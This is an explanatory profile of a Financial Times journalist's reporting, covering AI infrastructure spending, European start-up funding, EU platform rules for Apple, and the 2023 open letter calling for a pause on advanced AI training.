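Before any of these deals, Bradshaw interviewed two chip executives. In June 2024 he spoke to Rene Haas, the chief executive of Arm, which licenses chip designs, and in December 2024 to Hock Tan, who runs the chipmaker Broadcom. Tan expected heavy spending on AI to last until the end of the decade.

Tan had an interest in his forecast because Broadcom sells to the companies doing the spending, and by September 2025 OpenAI was planning to produce its own chips with Broadcom's help. Haas was not neutral about the boom either, since SoftBank is Arm's majority owner. Suppliers' forecasts still have some value because suppliers see their customers' plans earlier than most people do.

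Two years on, Tan's forecast looks good. Nvidia alone committed about $90bn to investments and partnerships in the 16 months to May 2026, according to the Financial Times. Those deals took about 40% of its operating cash flow in its latest financial year, compared with 6% at Alphabet, traditionally the biggest investor in start-ups among the large technology companies. In August, Nvidia and six financial institutions launched platforms intended to raise more than $500bn from outside investors for AI infrastructure. The first part of the Ohio site should open in 2028, and construction should continue until 2032, beyond the period Tan's forecast covered.

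But most of these are plans, as the $100bn was. Tan's forecast has several years left to run, and it was about how much companies would spend, not whether the spending would pay off. Spending could stay high until 2030 and still turn out to have been a bubble. Danni Hewson, an analyst at the investment platform AJ Bell, told Rooprai and Bautzer that decent returns were "the biggest test" and that nobody could judge them yet.

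One way to reduce the circularity is to find customers whose money doesn't come from Nvidia. *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang became AI's global salesman* (Acton, Bradshaw and Cornish, October 2025) describes Huang's efforts to persuade countries to build their own AI industries with Nvidia's technology. It opens with a party he held in London, where the prime minister, Keir Starmer, thanked him for his confidence in Britain. A government that buys chips with tax revenue adds demand that Nvidia hasn't funded. But Nvidia had just pledged £2bn to British AI start-ups, and Kahn expected some of that money to be spent on Nvidia's chips.

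## European start-ups, AI regulation and AI safety

Nvidia's £2bn pledge was about twice what Balderton Capital, a London venture capital firm, had raised the year before to invest across Europe. Bradshaw reported on Balderton's fundraising in August 2024, and in February 2025 he interviewed Harry Nelis of Accel, another venture capital firm. Both firms had to work out what European start-ups could do in AI with far less money than their American rivals.

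He has also covered the EU's rules for large technology companies, which affect how well start-ups can compete with them. In March 2023 he reported on a call for a six-month pause in AI development. This is the only story on AI safety with a confirmed Bradshaw byline.

### Balderton and the cost of AI

A venture capital firm raises money from pension funds and other institutions, buys shares in young companies, and hopes that a few grow enough to cover the losses on the many that fail. Balderton's $1.3bn consisted of $615mn for early-stage companies and $685mn for more established ones, according to Sifted's *Balderton raises $1.3bn to back European startups from early to late stages* (2024). The investors included the state-owned British Patient Capital and an American public pension fund.

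The Financial Times' *Revolut backer Balderton raises $1.3bn for European tech start-ups* (2024) presented the fundraising as a sign of "capital returning to Europe". Balderton's fundraising history only partly supports this. It had raised $600mn and $680mn for the equivalent funds in 2021, so the total grew by less than 2% in three years and fell after inflation. But 2021 was the height of the pandemic boom, so matching that total in a weaker market was an achievement.

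European start-ups raised $15.5bn in the second quarter of 2024, more than before the pandemic but less than during the boom, according to Dealroom data in Euronews (2024). American start-ups raised $55.6bn in the same quarter, according to PYMNTS. The two counts may include different kinds of deal, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

AI took 18% of European venture funding in the first part of that year, more than any other field. But Bernard Liautaud of Balderton told the FT, as Euronews reported, that he doubted the companies building the underlying technology were the most profitable investment, because building a great one took so much money. He thought start-ups could build products on top of that technology instead.

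The capital an AI lab needs matters to an early investor because raising it can dilute the investor's stake. Suppose a fund owns 10% of a lab, which then raises money five times, each time issuing new shares that amount to 20% of the enlarged company. If the fund buys none of them, its stake falls to about 3.3%, and the lab has to become about three times as valuable before the stake is worth what the fund paid for it. The fund could keep buying shares to protect its stake, but Jensen Huang later estimated that a gigawatt of capacity costs $50bn, and Balderton's two funds together would pay for less than 3% of that.

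Liautaud was therefore partly describing what his firm could afford. Balderton also backs only European companies, so it had missed many of the best-known AI start-ups in Silicon Valley, as PYMNTS noted in its summary of the FT story. An investor who has missed a boom has some reason to call it a bad investment. But the argument about dilution could still be right, and it applies to any fund of Balderton's size.

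Balderton did invest in some expensive AI. It was an early backer of Wayve, a London self-driving technology company that trains its own models. It co-led a later funding round with the American firm Eclipse and SoftBank's Vision Fund 2, according to Sifted. Nvidia, Microsoft and Uber also invested, and Uber promised a further $300mn to help Wayve launch robotaxis. Balderton seems to have objected less to AI research as such than to competing with the biggest labs on general-purpose models.

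### Harry Nelis and the case for Europe

Nelis was more bullish about the region, at least in the line the FT chose for its headline: "Many entrepreneurs realise Europe is a great place to start a business" (Financial Times' *Accel's Harry Nelis* (2025)). This is his view rather than Bradshaw's. He can compare Europe with Silicon Valley from experience, because he worked in Silicon Valley for more than a decade, as an engineer and as the founder of a software company, before joining Accel's London office in 2004 (Slush's *Harry Nelis* (2025)). He has also spent two decades investing in European companies such as Celonis and Miro, and Accel competes with other firms for the founders who might read the interview.

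Start-ups tend to produce more start-ups because employees who help one company grow learn how to do it, and some earn enough from their shares to start their own. French Tech Journal's *Spotlight Interview*, a separate conversation with Nelis, describes large French start-ups as a source of the next generation of entrepreneurs. Accel had backed several of them, including the car-sharing service BlaBlaCar and the medical booking service Doctolib.

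Accel's figures from November 2025 help to test whether Nelis's positive remark about business in general also applied to Europe's position in AI. Resultsense (2025) reports the European figures, the American total for models and the 66%. The other numbers in the table are calculated from these.

| Funding in 2025 | Europe | US | Europe relative to US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and AI applications | $30bn, including Israel | About $45bn | 66% |
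| Development of AI models | $4bn | $106bn | About 4% |
| Both | $34bn | About $151bn | About 22% |

An application company builds a product, such as software for lawyers, on a model that someone else has trained. European and Israeli application companies raised only 10% as much as American ones in 2016, so they had since closed much of the gap. But the 66% also covers cloud software companies, some of which may have little to do with AI, and it excludes model developers, which received most of the American money. Philippe Botteri, another Accel partner, concluded that European investors should concentrate on applications and not try to compete on compute.

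His advice has a drawback for start-ups. A company that builds on OpenAI's model depends on a supplier that can raise its prices or release a rival product. If several labs sell similar models, the start-up can switch, and competition between the labs should keep prices down. It is in a much weaker position if one model is clearly the best for its purpose. This risk is more serious for a founder with one company than for an investor who has shares in thirty application companies and can tolerate a few failures.

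Mistral, a French AI lab, did what Liautaud and Botteri had advised against. It has since raised €3bn at a valuation of about €21bn, according to CTech's *Mistral raises $3.5 billion at $24 billion valuation*, and expects to reach $1bn in annual recurring revenue. In dollars, the round was nearly as large as Accel's figure for all European model development in 2025. Mistral was three years old, so its first backers must have made very large paper gains.

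That counts against the argument that European investors should avoid AI models, but doesn't refute it. Liautaud was talking about where the best returns were likely to be, and one success is weak evidence about the average. Mistral's backers also may not have sold any shares. The round was small compared with American ones, at roughly an eighth of the $30bn that Nvidia alone agreed to put into OpenAI.

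### Start-ups and the rules for large companies

Application companies also need to reach customers, and on an iPhone that has long meant using Apple's App Store. Bradshaw covered the EU's attempt to change this under the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest technology platforms treat other businesses. In March 2024 he reported that Apple would let people in the EU download apps directly from developers' websites. This was Apple's third change that year to its plans for complying with the law, according to the summary on the Benton Institute's page of his articles. The change threatened part of a services business that brought Apple $85bn a year.

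New companies gained less from direct downloads than the headline suggested. Apple at first offered them only to developers that had been in its programme for two years and had an app with more than a million installations in the EU the year before, which excluded start-ups launching their first product. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500mn for a different App Store practice, limiting how developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere.

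The next month Bradshaw interviewed Luther Lowe, who runs public policy at Y Combinator, a Californian firm that invests in very young companies. Lowe lobbies for start-ups in Washington and Brussels. He previously spent years at the review site Yelp urging regulators to stop Google from favouring its own services in search results.

Y Combinator urged the White House in 2025 to back the Digital Markets Act, which applies to a handful of very large companies, but in 2024 it campaigned against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. These positions are consistent if its aim is to help small companies. Rules for platforms give start-ups more ways to reach customers, while founders may fear that safety rules will raise their costs or make it harder to get the models they build on. Supporters of SB 1047 replied that its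 thresholds were far above what an ordinary start-up would spend. Lowe is paid to make the start-ups' case, and Bradshaw may or may not agree with it.

### The call for a pause

Bradshaw's confirmed story on AI safety appeared on 29 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Benton Institute lists it under his name but doesn't show whether he had co-authors. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk and other tech experts call for ‘pause’ on advanced AI* (2023) carries the FT's text.

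The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit campaign group, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly. They also wanted independent experts to audit shared safety procedures. More than 1,100 people signed within hours, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

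The FT reported that Musk was one of the institute's biggest funders, which is useful context because his name was near the top of the letter. It also reported that some large technology companies were cutting their AI ethics teams. But it quoted nobody who opposed a pause and included no response from a lab. The story came out on the same day as the letter, so there may have been little time to get a lab's response.

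The FT also had to correct its story, which first counted Noam Shazeer, the founder of the chatbot company Character.ai, among the letter's signatories. Today in the Markets' *Musk and other tech experts call for 'pause' on advanced AI systems* shows that the FT updated the story after the institute removed him from the letter. The FT was more careful about OpenAI, reporting that nobody "identifying themselves" as an employee was among the first 1,000 signatories, which allowed for the possibility that the list was incomplete or wrong.

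No pause followed. Six months later the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, and Max Tegmark, who led the institute, told The Guardian that he had never expected it to stop the companies. He said many corporate leaders privately wanted a pause, but "no company can pause alone".

Several opponents had said much the same. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it a collective action problem, meaning that each company would lose by stopping unless the others stopped too. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to warn about AI, thought the research would move to China, according to Fortune (2023). The disagreement was therefore mostly about whether governments could make everyone stop at once. Tegmark's group thought they could, and Hinton's point about China was a reason to doubt it.

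Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, told the FT in June that a pause was "not plausibly implementable". He also called it absurd to spend so much time debating human extinction. These are separate objections, since a pause could be unworkable even if the danger were real. Cohere sold AI models, so a moratorium might have limited its plans. Musk said, also in June, that he hadn't thought anyone would agree to the pause, and he launched xAI in July.

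Bradshaw's story also described governments' plans. The UK was about to ask existing regulators to apply common principles to AI, without giving them new powers or money. The EU was preparing its AI Act, with fines of up to €30mn or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever was larger. The final Act raised the maximum to €35mn or 7% for prohibited uses of AI. Companies that provide general-purpose models, the kind the letter was about, face a lower maximum of €15mn or 3%. The European Commission gained the power to fine them only in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), more than three years after the signatories had asked labs to pause immediately.

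### Other safety stories and his own views

Bradshaw may not have kept following the subject. Criddle (2023) wrote the FT's report that May, *AI executives warn its threat to humanity rivals ‘pandemics and nuclear war’*. Bradshaw has no confirmed byline on the FT's coverage of the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, OpenAI's board crisis, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Mistral, Wayve, or Mustafa Suleyman's move from the start-up Inflection to Microsoft.

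There is also no known statement by Bradshaw on how dangerous AI is, and his choice of stories doesn't reveal his view. The pause story might suggest alarm about technology, but later in 2023 he also reported on an Oxford study of more than 2mn people that found no "smoking gun" for widespread harm to mental health from using the internet. If he has given an opinion on AI risk, it is most likely in the FT's podcasts or comment pages.
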